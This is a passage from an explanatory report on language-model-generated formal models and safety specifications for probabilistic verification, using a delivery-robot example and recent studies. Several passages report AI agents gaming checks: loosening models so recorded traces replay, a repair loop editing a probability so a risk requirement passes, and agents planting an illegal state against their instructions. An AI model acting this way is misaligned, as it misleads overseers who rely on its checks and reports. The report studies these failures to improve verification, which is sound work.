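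In SysMoBench, difficulty depended heavily on the size of the system. Cheng and colleagues tested four language models from mid-2025 and kept the best of five runs for each. They measured conformance, the share of the real system's recorded actions that the TLA+ model reproduces without a mismatch. For the spinlock, all four reached 100% when they translated the code statement by statement. Etcd Raft, which keeps copies of data consistent across servers, has about ten times as much code, and the best conformance there was 15.38%. That draft still satisfied 92.31% of the properties expected of the system, so it would have looked nearly finished to someone who checked only the properties.

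Across the benchmark, the drafts violated 8.3% of the safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and 41.9% of the liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning about time. The safety figure may also be lower because a model that omits much of a system's behaviour omits many of the ways it can go wrong. Even so, generated models reproduced known bugs in five systems, which requires only one faithful path through the model, whereas ruling bugs out requires every path to be faithful.

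Most of these figures describe language models that are now well out of date, so the success rates are poor guides to what current systems can do. Newcomb and Ochoa also complain of outdated models in their 34 articles, where the newest were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, each in a single study. The gap between output that runs and output that is right should last longer, because it comes from what the automatic checks measure. Newcomb and Ochoa add that several studies barely evaluated meaning and mainly checked whether the output parsed or compiled.

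### Generated Markov decision processes

Saccon and colleagues report the best results for probabilistic models, in 15 small cases. These involved a robot arm offering building blocks to a person, a vehicle crossing a factory, and a robot carrying balls between rooms. GPT-4o's rules needed small corrections in at most three cases, for example where it had shortened a variable name. GPT-5-mini's rules needed none. The prompts for the first two scenarios contained worked examples of the same kind of task, which made those cases easier. The language models also didn't have to estimate any probabilities. Saccon and colleagues say language models cannot infer them and an expert has to supply them.

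*A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, December 2025) turns a free-text description into an MDP and then trains a policy. A chain of language-model agents extracts the known parameters, the objective, the quantities the policy controls and the constraints. Other agents turn these into states, actions and rewards, describe how the environment changes, and write the training code. When the code crashes, the error message goes back to the agent that wrote it. Some agents rate their confidence in their own output and can ask a human expert if doubts remain.

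In one of the five tasks, a drone with limited energy delivers parcels on a 50 × 50 grid. Over 20 trials, A-LAMP using GPT-4o got the model right in 80%, produced code that ran in 95%, and trained a policy that completed the task in 45%. For GPT-4o with a single prompt, the figures were 35%, 55% and 10%. In a stock-keeping task, A-LAMP scored 100%, 55% and 30%, and the single prompt scored 65%, 5% and 5%.

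Je-Gal and colleagues count a model as right if its states, actions and rewards are correct and complete. Their definition omits the transitions, on which any safety claim depends. Some of the models they print contain mistakes, even though the runs that produced them ended in a successful policy. The model for balancing a pole on a cart requires the cart's position and velocity never to be negative, although the cart can move left and right in the task description. The drone model equates the energy consumed with the number of moves, although each delivery also uses two units. The model for scheduling users on a wireless network leaves the quality of each user's connection to be "updated externally" and doesn't specify how it changes.

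The policies succeeded anyway, for reasons that have little to do with the written models. The cart task used a ready-made simulator. In the wireless task, the best policy picks the user with the fastest connection at each moment, regardless of what happens next. Storm could not compute a reachability probability from a model that leaves out what happens next, because the probability depends on it.

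### Tasks with no route to success

A training environment has to let the agent succeed, and generated ones often don't. For *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models generate 500 websites, such as shops and banks, with 6,842 tasks for AI agents to practise on. Only 48.6% of the tasks in the raw websites had a bounded executable trace, meaning they could be completed in a limited number of steps. Zhang and colleagues sort the defects into broken links and unreachable pages, invalid content, contradictions between pages, and missing controls or steps. Missing controls or steps were less common than most of the other defects but the most likely to block a task.

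Fixed rules for links, database formats and the like raised the feasible share only to 53.2%. Zhang and colleagues raised it to 94.8% by combining such rules with language-model verifiers and targeted repairs, which took about 18 minutes per website. People trying the tasks succeeded 91.4% of the time, up from 36.9%. Only marked events, such as submitting an order, may change the simulated website's database, and a program rejects changes to any field the event isn't allowed to alter.

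This test is unsuitable for a safety model because it passes if a single route to success exists, whereas a bound on risk is valid only if the model contains every significant route to harm. Missing routes to harm are also harder to notice, because a model in which the robot cannot fall looks safe, while an online shop in which nobody can place an order is plainly broken.

### Errors that no parser or solver reports

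The robot example shows how modelling errors affect a result. Each error in the table is a change to the PRISM file above or an omission from it. The real risk is 4.5% in every row except the one on the omitted failure mode, where it is 5.5%.

| Error | What the draft does | Computed risk | Automatic warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing transition | Has no command for reversing on a wet floor, so the robot stays at the edge | 0.4% | Dead end, unless the draft adds a loop |
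| Invented independence | Uses averages for all floors: 0.1 for reaching the edge, 0.2 for a fall from it | 2.2% | None |
| Wrong probability | Has 0.03 instead of 0.3 for reaching the edge on a wet floor | 0.8% | None if the probabilities sum to 1 |
| Omitted failure mode | Leaves out a sensor fault that sends the robot down the stairs on one trip in 100 | 4.5% | None |
| Unsafe state made unreachable | Returns the robot to the corridor after every attempt to reverse | 0% | None |

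Tools can detect a missing transition only if its absence leaves a state with no outgoing transitions. The quick fix is to add a loop that keeps the robot where it is, which removes the warning and gives a risk of 0.4%. The program by Saccon and colleagues adds such a loop by design whenever an effect cannot apply in the current state. A misspelt name in the rules could therefore stop part of a model from changing instead of producing an error.

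The row on invented independence describes the original toy model. Both of its averages are correct, but without the variable `wet` the model cannot represent that a wet floor makes the robot more likely both to reach the edge and to fall from there. The same error occurs when a draft gives two sensors separate failure rates although they share a power supply.

Wrong probabilities can affect the result more than the policy does, as in the board game that Volk and colleagues analyse. The best chance of winning is 0.63 with a fair die, but it can lie anywhere between 0.43 and 0.80 if each face's probability may differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36. Some wrong probabilities come from a program's defaults. In an example from Saccon and colleagues, a person picks up a certain block with probability 0.75 and can put it on either of two towers. Their program splits this probability equally, assigning 0.375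 to each tower, even if the person usually chooses the same one.

Storm also accepts intervals, which show uncertainty that a single number leaves out. If the chance of reaching the edge on a wet floor is between 0.2 and 0.4, the robot's overall risk is between 3.0% and 6.1%. Choosing the interval still requires measurements of the real robot.

No tool can detect an omitted failure mode, since nothing in the file refers to it. Language models may be especially prone to such omissions with well-known systems. Cheng and colleagues observed that language models sometimes imitated classic TLA+ models from their training data and missed what was specific to the system they were modeling.

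A draft can make an unsafe state unreachable by treating a requirement as a fact about the environment. For example, a language model may turn the requirement "the robot must not fall down the stairs" into a model in which the robot cannot fall. In A-LAMP's drone model, one constraint is that the energy never drops below zero along the route. That is a reasonable demand on the policy, but if the environment enforced it, the drone could never run out of energy, which is the failure the task description warns about. With an extra query, Storm can compute the highest probability of reaching each unsafe state under any policy, and a zero is suspicious if the sources describe that state as possible. The query doesn't help if the draft blocks only some of the routes to an unsafe state, as in the first row of the table.

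The repair loop can itself introduce errors of this kind. Newcomb and Ochoa describe PAT-Agent, a tool that checks a generated model against the user's requirements and edits the model until they hold. This makes sense when designing a new program, which ought to satisfy its requirements, but it would be a serious mistake for an environment model. If the requirement limits the robot's risk to 1% and the model gives 4.5%, a small edit, such as changing a 0.3 in the model to 0.03, would make the check pass. The loop should therefore test the draft only against known facts about the surroundings, and should not show the language model whether the safety requirement holds.

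Newcomb and Ochoa suggest generating several drafts, because the same prompt can produce a correct model one time and a flawed one the next. A reviewer can look for errors where two drafts give different risks, but drafts that agree may both have left out the same thing. Omissions are hard to notice when the reviewer starts from the model file, so it is better to start from the sources, list every way the robot has fallen or could fall, and then look for each one in the model.

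## Testing a generated model against the real system

The delivery robot's certificate assumes a 0.1 probability that the robot ends up at the edge of the staircase. If the true probability is 0.3, the risk from the corridor, c, satisfies c = 0.3 × (0.8c + 0.2), so c is 0.06/0.76, or 7.9%. The checker still accepts the certificate for 2.2%.

Only evidence from outside a generated model can reveal where it differs from the real system. Engineers can replay recorded runs in the model, try to make the real system do something the model rules out, compare the model's probabilities with observed frequencies, and ask others to build alternative models independently.

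### Replaying recorded runs

A trace records what a system did, step by step. Testers can cut it into windows, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. They put the model in the first state, apply the action and check whether the model can produce the second state. If it can't, the model has probably left out or misdescribed something the system did. One recorded fall would be enough to reject the previous section's draft in which the robot always reverses safely. The conformance scores that Cheng and colleagues reported for SysMoBench come from this kind of test.

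In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) had four of Anthropic's Claude models describe a spinlock in JavaScript. All four drafts parsed, ran without errors and satisfied three expert-written properties, including that two threads never hold the lock at once. Dubray then tested the drafts against 28 windows of execution recorded from the real operating-system kernel. Opus 4.8's draft reproduced 89.3% of them, Fable 5's and Sonnet 4.6's each reproduced 50%, and Haiku 4.5's reproduced 21.4%. Haiku's draft could never leave its initial state. It satisfied the properties because a lock that nobody can take causes no conflicts. It reproduced six windows because nothing changed in them, and failed on the other 22.

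A replay can also fail because the draft and the test don't match. Fable's draft released the lock correctly in runs from the initial state, but it failed all 11 windows in which a thread released the lock. The draft kept each thread's status in an extra variable that the recorded windows did not include, so the replay started with the wrong status. With a simpler format, based on the way TLA+ defines the next state, all 40 drafts for the spinlock and a distributed lock service passed every check, but none of 20 single-attempt drafts for the much larger Etcd Raft did.

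Generated models match the real system much better when they are repaired repeatedly. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write TLA+ models from a system's code, record traces of the running system, and revise the models until they could reproduce the traces. The models for all 48 systems they tried needed repair. On five of the systems, Specula with Opus 4.8 reached 100% conformance, compared with 70% for the same language model as an ordinary coding agent and 75% with standard TLA+ tools.

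A loop that repairs a model until the recorded traces replay will score well on replay, so later tests of the repaired models are better evidence of their accuracy. A model checker searched these models for violations of expected properties, and agents tried to reproduce the violations in the real code. Of these violations, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% came from faults in the models or the properties, which shows that a model can replay every recorded trace and still be wrong.

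Agents can also cheat on a replay test. If a recorded vote in an election between servers doesn't fit the model, the agent can change the model to let servers vote for any candidate. Every recorded election then replays, but the model also permits elections that break the real system's rules. Replay can't detect this because it checks only that the recorded events are possible. Cheng and colleagues therefore also check each repaired model against known properties of the protocol. For a safety bound, extra behaviour is less dangerous than hard-coding the recorded steps and getting the rest wrong, because giving the environment more choices can raise the computed worst-case risk but never lower it. Testing on traces the agent has never seen can reveal hard-coding, and Dubray used such traces to confirm that the successful repairs were not just memorised answers.

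Replay also doesn't test whether the model's probabilities are correct. The robot's model allows a slip towards the staircase whether it assigns that slip a probability of 0.1 or 0.3, so every real trip can be replayed either way.

### Provoking behaviour the model rules out

A model that omits a transition implies that the transition never happens. In the robot's model, for example, no transition leads directly to a fall from the corridor or from waiting. A tester can put the robot on a safety line and try to cause such a fall by covering a sensor, bumping into the robot or loading it unevenly. One such fall refutes the model, but if the robot doesn't fall, the test shows only that these attempts did not work.

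Recordings of normal operation often lack the cases that would expose errors in a model. In the existing tests of the kernel's spinlock, only one thread ever used the lock, so Dubray wrote a scenario in which two threads compete for it.

Such searches are cheap for software, because testers can control faults and timing. Specula's agents insert delays into a program to force a particular order of events, and they used this method to reproduce a deadlock that had been in a widely used library for parallel programs since 2021. Checking a whole system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57. However, the agents need supervision. When Cheng and colleagues used the weaker Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage. In six cases the agent triggered the supposed bug by planting an illegal state in the running system, which its instructions forbade.

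For robots, people often search in a simulator instead. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) trains a neural-network controller and then samples simulated scenarios. If the sampling ends without a violation, the probability of a violation is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, where the user chooses both numbers. This is evidence about the controller, but the simulator is also a model of the environment, and the search cannot find anything that the simulator rules out. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) also tests its verified controllers on a real quadrotor and a real cart balancing a pole. The controllers were more robust than those from established methods, including under disturbances. Success on hardware is also evidence that the simulator is accurate, though only for the conditions of those experiments.

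### Bounding a probability from data

Counting outcomes in the real system can expose a wrong probability in the model. If the model puts the chance of reaching the edge at 0.1 but the true chance is 0.3, about 15 of 50 passes through the corridor will end at the edge. If the model were right, 15 or more would end there in fewer than one in 10,000 such experiments, so its figure can hardly be right.

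Counting can also expose the unfounded independence assumption in the previous section's draft, which used averages for wet and dry floors. The draft predicts a fall on 20% of visits to the edge, but the real logs would show about 41%, because most of those visits happen on wet floors.

Agreement is weaker evidence. Five slips in 50 passes match 0.1 exactly, but at 95% confidence they are also compatible with a chance of 0.19, which would double the robot's risk. It is safer to certify every value that the data allow. Suppose the robot slips 100 times in 1,000 passes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives an upper bound on the true chance p with 99% confidence:

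```
p ≤ 100/1000 + √( ln(1/0.01) / (2 × 1000) ) = 0.1 + 0.048 = 0.148
```

The confidence level means that if the engineers repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would be too low in at most 1% of cases. The new certificate gives 0.034 for the corridor and 0.228 for the edge:

```
corridor:  0.148 × 0.228     = 0.0337   at most 0.034   holds
edge:      0.8 × 0.034 + 0.2 = 0.2272   at most 0.228   holds
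```

A smaller chance of slipping only lowers the left side of the corridor line, so this one check covers every value from 0 to 0.148. The certificate now guarantees a risk of at most 3.4%, up from 2.2%. If the true chance of slipping were 0.3, the log would contain about 300 slips and the upper bound on that chance would be about 0.348. No certificate could then guarantee a risk below 9.6%.

Hoeffding's inequality is simple but conservative. The Clopper–Pearson method, designed for yes-or-no outcomes, gives 0.124 for the same data and a risk of about 2.8%.

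All these figures assume that the engineers know the other probabilities and that the passes were independent and took place under deployment conditions. Suppose the engineers also have to measure the chance of falling from the edge, and they see 20 falls in 100 trials there. To keep 99% confidence overall, they can allow a 0.5% chance of error for each of the two bounds. The upper bounds are then 0.151 for reaching the edge and 0.363 for falling from it, and the guaranteed limit on the risk rises to 6.1%.

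Passes are not independent if the same condition, such as a wet floor, affects many of them. Suppose one day in five is wet, and the slip rate is 5% on a dry floor and 30% on a wet one, as in the previous section. The average slip rate is still 10%. But if the 1,000 passes come from only ten days, there is an 11% chance that all ten were dry, in which case the bound will usually be below 10%. Overall, the bound is too low about 7% of the time instead of 1%.

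The engineers must also fix the number of passes in advance. If they recalculate after every hundred passes and stop as soon as they like the answer, the 99% confidence level no longer holds. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, find this mistake in most earlier work on learning MDPs from samples. Those methods repeatedly collect samples, compute intervals and solve the resulting model until the answer is precise enough, but they allow the full probability of error again in each round.

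One remedy is to plan ten calculations and allow each a 0.1% chance of error. After 1,000 passes, the robot's bound is then 0.159 and the guaranteed risk is 3.6%. Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which give an interval after every sample, with a single probability of error covering all the intervals together. Their tool needed, on average, about a fiftieth as many samples as the previous state of the art.

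### Interval MDPs and robust verification

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper limit instead of a single probability. It allows any probabilities that lie within the limits and sum to 1. Robust verification computes the result for the least favourable choice, as if an opponent controlled the environment. For a fixed policy, the worst-case risk r in a state s is:

```
r(s) = the largest value of  Σ p(s') × r(s')  over all allowed p
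```

The sum runs over the possible next states s', with r equal to 1 for harm and 0 where harm is no longer possible. To find the largest value, the solver first gives every next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the riskiest states up to their upper limits. For the robot, the limits are 0 to 0.148 for the edge and 0.852 to 1 for the dock, so the worst case is 0.148 for the edge and 0.852 for the dock. To find a robust policy, the solver also picks the action with the smallest worst-case risk in each state.

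Intervals become wide when a model has many transitions. Suppose the 1,000 passes cover 100 floor tiles, with ten passes and one slip on each. If the engineers bound each tile separately at 99% overall confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.78 on each tile's slip chance. If all tiles have the same slip chance, the engineers can pool the data, which brings the bound back to 0.148. But if one tile is much more slippery than the rest, the pooled bound can understate its slip chance.

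*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses more complicated relationships of this kind. In one task, a simulated Mars rover receives commands over unreliable channels, and known formulas link the chance of successful communication at each position to a few unknown reliabilities. From 100,000 runs, at 99.9% confidence, ordinary intervals put the best policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.797, and using the formulas narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515.

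The method also tests the formulas, which would be useful when a language model wrote them. Each interval limits the possible reliabilities, and if no values satisfy all the limits, that is evidence that the formulas are wrong. However, wrong formulas can still fit the data by chance, and the narrow range may then exclude the true value.

If the interval for a transition's probability includes zero, the transition may not exist. A robot that keeps pushing at a sticking door will eventually get through if every push has the same nonzero chance of success, however small, but never if that chance is zero. Kueffner and colleagues note that no finite number of samples can settle such questions unless the engineers know which transitions exist or have a lower bound on their probabilities. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that with intervals that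 include zero, checking complex requirements over time becomes similar to solving a game against the environment.

### Rare events and changed conditions

If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so n trials without the event rule out only rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence.

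The sensor fault in the previous section makes the robot fall down the stairs on one trip in 100. A log of 100 trips has a 37% chance of containing no such fall. After 1,000 trips without a fall, the engineers can be 95% confident that the fall rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million trips without a fall, which would take 82 years at 100 trips a day.

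More data doesn't help if conditions change. If the engineers record only dry days, the interval for the chance of slipping narrows around 5%, even though the chance on a wet floor is 30%. A new policy can also change the conditions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent's actions influence the data it observes, and that the distribution of states shifts with the policy. If the old policy waited whenever the floor was wet, its log contains almost no drives across a wet floor, so a policy that always drives will face conditions the log barely covers.

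Predictive accuracy on old data is not enough for a safety case. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to associate poor visibility with collisions. A safety case also needs to establish what happens when visibility itself deteriorates, which is a causal question. Monitoring the system in operation can detect some changes, but the original guarantee doesn't cover the new conditions.

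### Rival models from independent authors

A second author can write another model of the system without seeing the first. Software can then look for a short sequence of events that only one of the models allows, and an engineer can try that sequence on the real system. *MANTRA* (2026) applies a related idea to testing whether AI agents follow written rules. It generates a formal world model independently of the compliance checks and refines the results in a validation loop.

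If nobody can resolve a disagreement between two models, one certificate can cover both. The values 0.08 for the corridor and 0.264 for the edge satisfy the robot's inequalities whether the chance of a slip is 0.1 or 0.3.

Rival models can share a mistake, just as repeated drafts from one language model can. In Dubray's first experiment, the three better drafts failed the same three of the 17 windows for taking the lock. In those windows, a thread takes a free lock with a call that doesn't wait, which is rarer in textbooks and training data than a call that does. Claude models wrote all the drafts from the same kind of prompt. The drafts would be more independent if they came from people or from different developers' language models, preferably using different sources, such as the manual for one and accident reports for the other.

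### Models that only need to contain the truth

No test can prove a model complete. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Specula's models may differ from the real code in ways that nobody has caught, and that its list of properties may have gaps.

A safety bound holds if it is computed over a set of models that includes a correct one, even if many of the others are wrong. Suppose the engineers leave the wet floor out of the robot's model but let the chance of a slip range from 0.05 to 0.3 and the chance of a fall from the edge range from 0.1 to 0.6. The opponent may choose new values from these ranges at every step. This set covers the real robot on both wet and dry floors, even though the model has no variable for wetness. The resulting bound is conservative. It is 20.5%, the risk on a permanently wet floor, while the true overall risk is 4.5%. The interval from 0 to 0.148 would be too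 narrow for the chance of a slip, because it covers only uncertainty about the average and excludes the slip rate on a wet floor.

Engineers can similarly account for unknown causes by adding a transition for falls from any other cause. If 1,000 independent trips under deployment conditions include no such fall, they can say with 95% confidence that its probability is at most 0.3% per trip. This limit covers the sensor fault even if nobody thought of it beforehand, as long as someone notices and records every fall.

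A set can also be too wide to be useful. The rover's range from 0 to 0.797 may well contain the true value, but it gives no assurance that the rover will ever succeed. Widening the intervals also doesn't help with a harm that the model has no state for. For example, if the model has no state for the robot knocking a person down the stairs, a trip where that happens still counts as a success once the robot reaches its dock.

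## Writing and auditing the safety specification

A model checker tests only the written requirement, however accurate the environment model is. For the delivery robot, the requirement starts as "the robot must not fall", which is too vague to check. Somebody has to decide what counts as a fall, how long the requirement applies, which starting states it covers, and what probability of falling is acceptable.

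### From a sentence to a formula

PCTL, the logic introduced at the start, is a variant of an older logic called CTL, which can require something of every run of a system or of at least one run. As *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) sets out, PCTL replaces those two options with a probability limit. In PRISM's notation, the simplest candidate for the robot is:

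```
P<=0.01 [ F "fallen" ]
```

This has the same form as the earlier 1% limit on collisions, with F ("at some point") in place of ◊. Its counterpart G means "always", so `G !"fallen"` holds for a run in which the robot never falls.

**What counts as falling** depends on which states the model labels "fallen". In the model with the wet floor, that is only the state in which the robot has gone down the stairs. A robot that tips over in the corridor is not in that state, and neither is one that somebody catches on the first step. If the sentence was meant to cover these cases, the model needs more states, because changing the formula cannot add them.

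The horizon in this model is one trip, since docking and falling both end the trip. A robot with a 1% risk of falling per trip that makes 100 independent trips a day will fall at least once on most days. To keep the risk of a fall below 1% over a year, the risk limit per trip would have to be about one in 3.6 million. If the model instead started a new trip after each docking and ran forever, a robot that always drives would eventually fall with probability 1, so it could not meet any useful risk limit. PCTL can also limit the number of steps, but a limit of one step gives a risk of zero because a robot starting in the corridor needs at least two steps to fall.

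**The starting state** matters because model checkers normally report the result for the initial state. There, before anyone knows whether the floor is wet, the risk is 4.5%. In the corridor on a wet floor it is 20.5%. A limit of 5% therefore holds at the start and fails on every wet trip. If the file also labels the corridor, a stricter formula can apply the limit there every time:

```
P>=1 [ G ("corridor" => P<=0.05 [ F "fallen" ]) ]
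```

It requires that, with probability 1, the risk is at most 5% whenever the robot is in the corridor.

**Setting the acceptable probability** is a decision about values. Ammann wants ARIA's programme to develop ways for the people affected to deliberate over acceptable risk, and ways to combine their preferences when they disagree. She also suggests setting risk limits relative to the risk of doing nothing, which would matter for a treatment-planning program because untreated patients are also at risk.

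Requirements for software agents can take the same form. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of requiring that the probability of an agent accessing data without prior authentication stay below 0.01. None of the studies it covers used PRISM-style checking of PCTL formulas on language-model agents' plans.

### Two formulas that look right

Suppose a language model drafts one formula for "the robot must not fall" and another for a separate requirement about wet floors:

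```
A:  P>=0.99 [ F !"fallen" ]
B:  P<=0.01 [ F ("fallen" & wet) ]
```

Formula A holds for any robot, including one that always drives straight down the stairs, because F requires only that there is some moment at which the robot has not fallen, and every trip begins with such a moment. The formula resembles the sentence "with probability at least 99%, the robot does not fall", but expressing that requires G in place of F. With G, the probability would be 95.5%, and the robot would not meet the 99% requirement.

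Formula B correctly limits the chance that a trip ends in a fall on a wet floor. In the full model that chance is 4.1%, so the robot fails. But if the model sets the variable `wet` to false at the start and contains no command that changes it, no run can reach a state where the robot has fallen on a wet floor. The checker then computes a probability of 0, and the robot passes.

### Methods of audit

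A vacuity check can catch B. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) calls a formula vacuous if some part of it can be replaced with any other formula without changing the verdict. If "fallen" is replaced with "true", B depends only on the chance of ever being on a wet floor. That chance is still 0 in the faulty model, so B passes whatever "fallen" means. The paper cites hardware engineers' experience that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

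A requirement of the form "whenever X happens, Y must hold" is vacuous if X can never happen. Tools can automate the check for this, the most common case. The tool in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) adds a query on whether X can happen. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), which verifies programs for industrial controllers, found 2 vacuous properties among 207. One of them guarded against a fault state that the program could never enter. Another 144 properties had a form that the check does not cover.

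Vacuity checks miss formula A because replacing "fallen" with "true" makes the formula false. For the same reason, they also miss the plain formula `P<=0.01 [ F "fallen" ]` in a model where the robot cannot fall. The right test there is the earlier query for the highest probability of a fall under any policy.

To catch A, an auditor can build a broken robot that falls on every trip, since a specification that accepts this robot is useless. A second robot with a risk of 1.5% tests whether the limit is in the right place, and a robot known to be safe enough tests whether the specification is too strict. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the same two-sided test for ordinary programs. A specification should accept correct behaviour, which Lahiri calls soundness (a different sense from the soundness of a checker), and reject incorrect behaviour, which he calls completeness. Inputs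 paired with correct outputs test soundness, and the same inputs paired with altered outputs test completeness.

Lahiri gives the example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found 60 such gaps among 1,006 specifications that people had reviewed. One of these specifications was for a program that should return the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for both if the number is missing, but it also accepted −9 and −8. Lahiri warns that the altered outputs need to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. The method also cannot reveal a kind of harm that the auditor did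 not think to build into a broken system.

People who know the requirement but not the formal logic can help write and audit the specification by judging worked examples. An auditor could describe a case in which the robot slides down one step and stops, and ask whether it counts as a fall. Lahiri's TiCoder system picks examples on which AI-written programs for the same request give different outputs, and the user accepts or rejects each example. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

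Reading formulas is hard even for specialists. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) documents misconceptions among both students and researchers about linear temporal logic, which is similar to PCTL but has no probabilities. *STL* (2023) reports that participants in that earlier research were more accurate at matching formulas to specific runs than its own participants were at judging whether a formula held for all possible runs. This favours using worked examples, although the earlier participants had more training in logic.

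Another option is to translate the formula back into plain language. Formula A becomes "with probability at least 99%, there is a moment when the robot has not fallen", which is clearly not the intended requirement. The translator should not see the original sentence, because it may repeat it. It should also spell out the labels, so that "fallen" becomes "has gone down the stairs" and a reader can ask whether tipping over should count too. Translation does not help with formula B, which reads correctly because the fault is in the model.

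Finally, a second author can write the specification independently. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used this method to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with human-written specifications. AI agents wrote their own specifications and tried to prove them equivalent to the originals. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 originals, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. In 15 cases the original joined a condition and its consequence with "and" where it needed "if … then". When the agents instead wrote programs and tried to prove that they met the original specifications, they found only about half of the faulty ones, because a program can easily satisfy a specification that is too weak.

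A disagreement may come from an ambiguous description rather than an error. In 13 tasks, the agents' version and the original were both defensible readings of the description. Agreement can also mislead. CLEVER's test, for example, counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one. Independent authors may also make the same mistake. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models handled most requirements well, but several reversed the same "if … then" statement.

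Agents can also look for contradictions. During the development of *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software, agents could submit a proof that a specification was false for the reference program, impossible to satisfy, or in conflict with another. They flagged 38 specifications this way, many of which lacked a condition on the permitted inputs.

### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

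Most measurements concern program contracts, which consist of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the result. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 contracts that a verifier had accepted for Java programs. Language models wrote about 95% of them, and two older tools wrote the rest. Of these contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% of cases the language model had changed the program. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the tests with correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of those with wrong outputs.

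The acceptance rate can be badly misleading. Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest rate of any method, but in 90.7% of its accepted contracts that had a postcondition, the preconditions ruled out every valid input, so the verifier had nothing left to check.

Simple checks for emptiness catch only a small share of specification errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system that translates sentences into linear temporal logic. Of its formulas, 86.2% were grammatical, satisfiable and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the same meaning as the reference. The general-purpose language models it was compared with did worse, though they were from 2024.

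A specification can also copy the faults of the system it is meant to test. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models a requirement in plain language together with a C program that might be wrong. Each model wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs. When a wrong program passed verification, the specification had more often copied the program's error than been too weak to catch it (27 cases against 6 for GPT-5.5). Repeated repair sometimes made this worse, because the feedback pushed the specification towards the faulty code. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and they could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, so its true success rate may be higher. For the robot, the person or model writing the formula should see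 the requirement but not the policy, to avoid copying the policy's errors.

With tools and more time, recent models do much better on small tasks. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, Claude Opus 4.6 with a set of general guidelines wrote acceptable specifications for 157 of the 161 tasks, about twice as many as the benchmark's builders did. The agents themselves judged which specifications were acceptable, and the researchers inspected the agents' reasoning. On Xie and colleagues' harder competitive-programming tasks, GPT-5.5 wrote correct specifications only 57.16% of the time.

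Better feedback also helps. Misu and colleagues let coding agents see how their contracts scored against correct and incorrect outputs. With this feedback, the share of OpenAI Codex's contracts that were adequate on tests it had not seen rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one.

### A proved library with two faults

All these audits start from an existing specification, and a case from April 2026 shows what can happen where there is none. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved it correct in the proof assistant Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

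The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the work would not give up on code it knew had been proved correct. The author then left the agent to run 16 fuzzers, and after 105 million runs it had found two faults.

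The first bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives. When given a 156-byte file marked as containing several exabytes of data, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. No theorem covered this code. The compression theorem could not have helped, because it applies only to data that the library itself has compressed, and an attacker can send any data.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requests a huge block of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the size, which can push the total past the largest number the computer can store and wrap it round to a small one. The program then writes far more data than the block can hold. This fault affected every version of Lean up to that point. It was not in the kernel that checks proofs, so the theorems remained valid, but they depended on the assumption that the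 runtime worked correctly.

The fuzzers found no memory faults in the proved code, which is strong evidence that the proofs were worth having. An auditor could have predicted the first fault by listing the library's parts and noting which had no theorem. This check doesn't require understanding the theorems.

### How much specification people can audit

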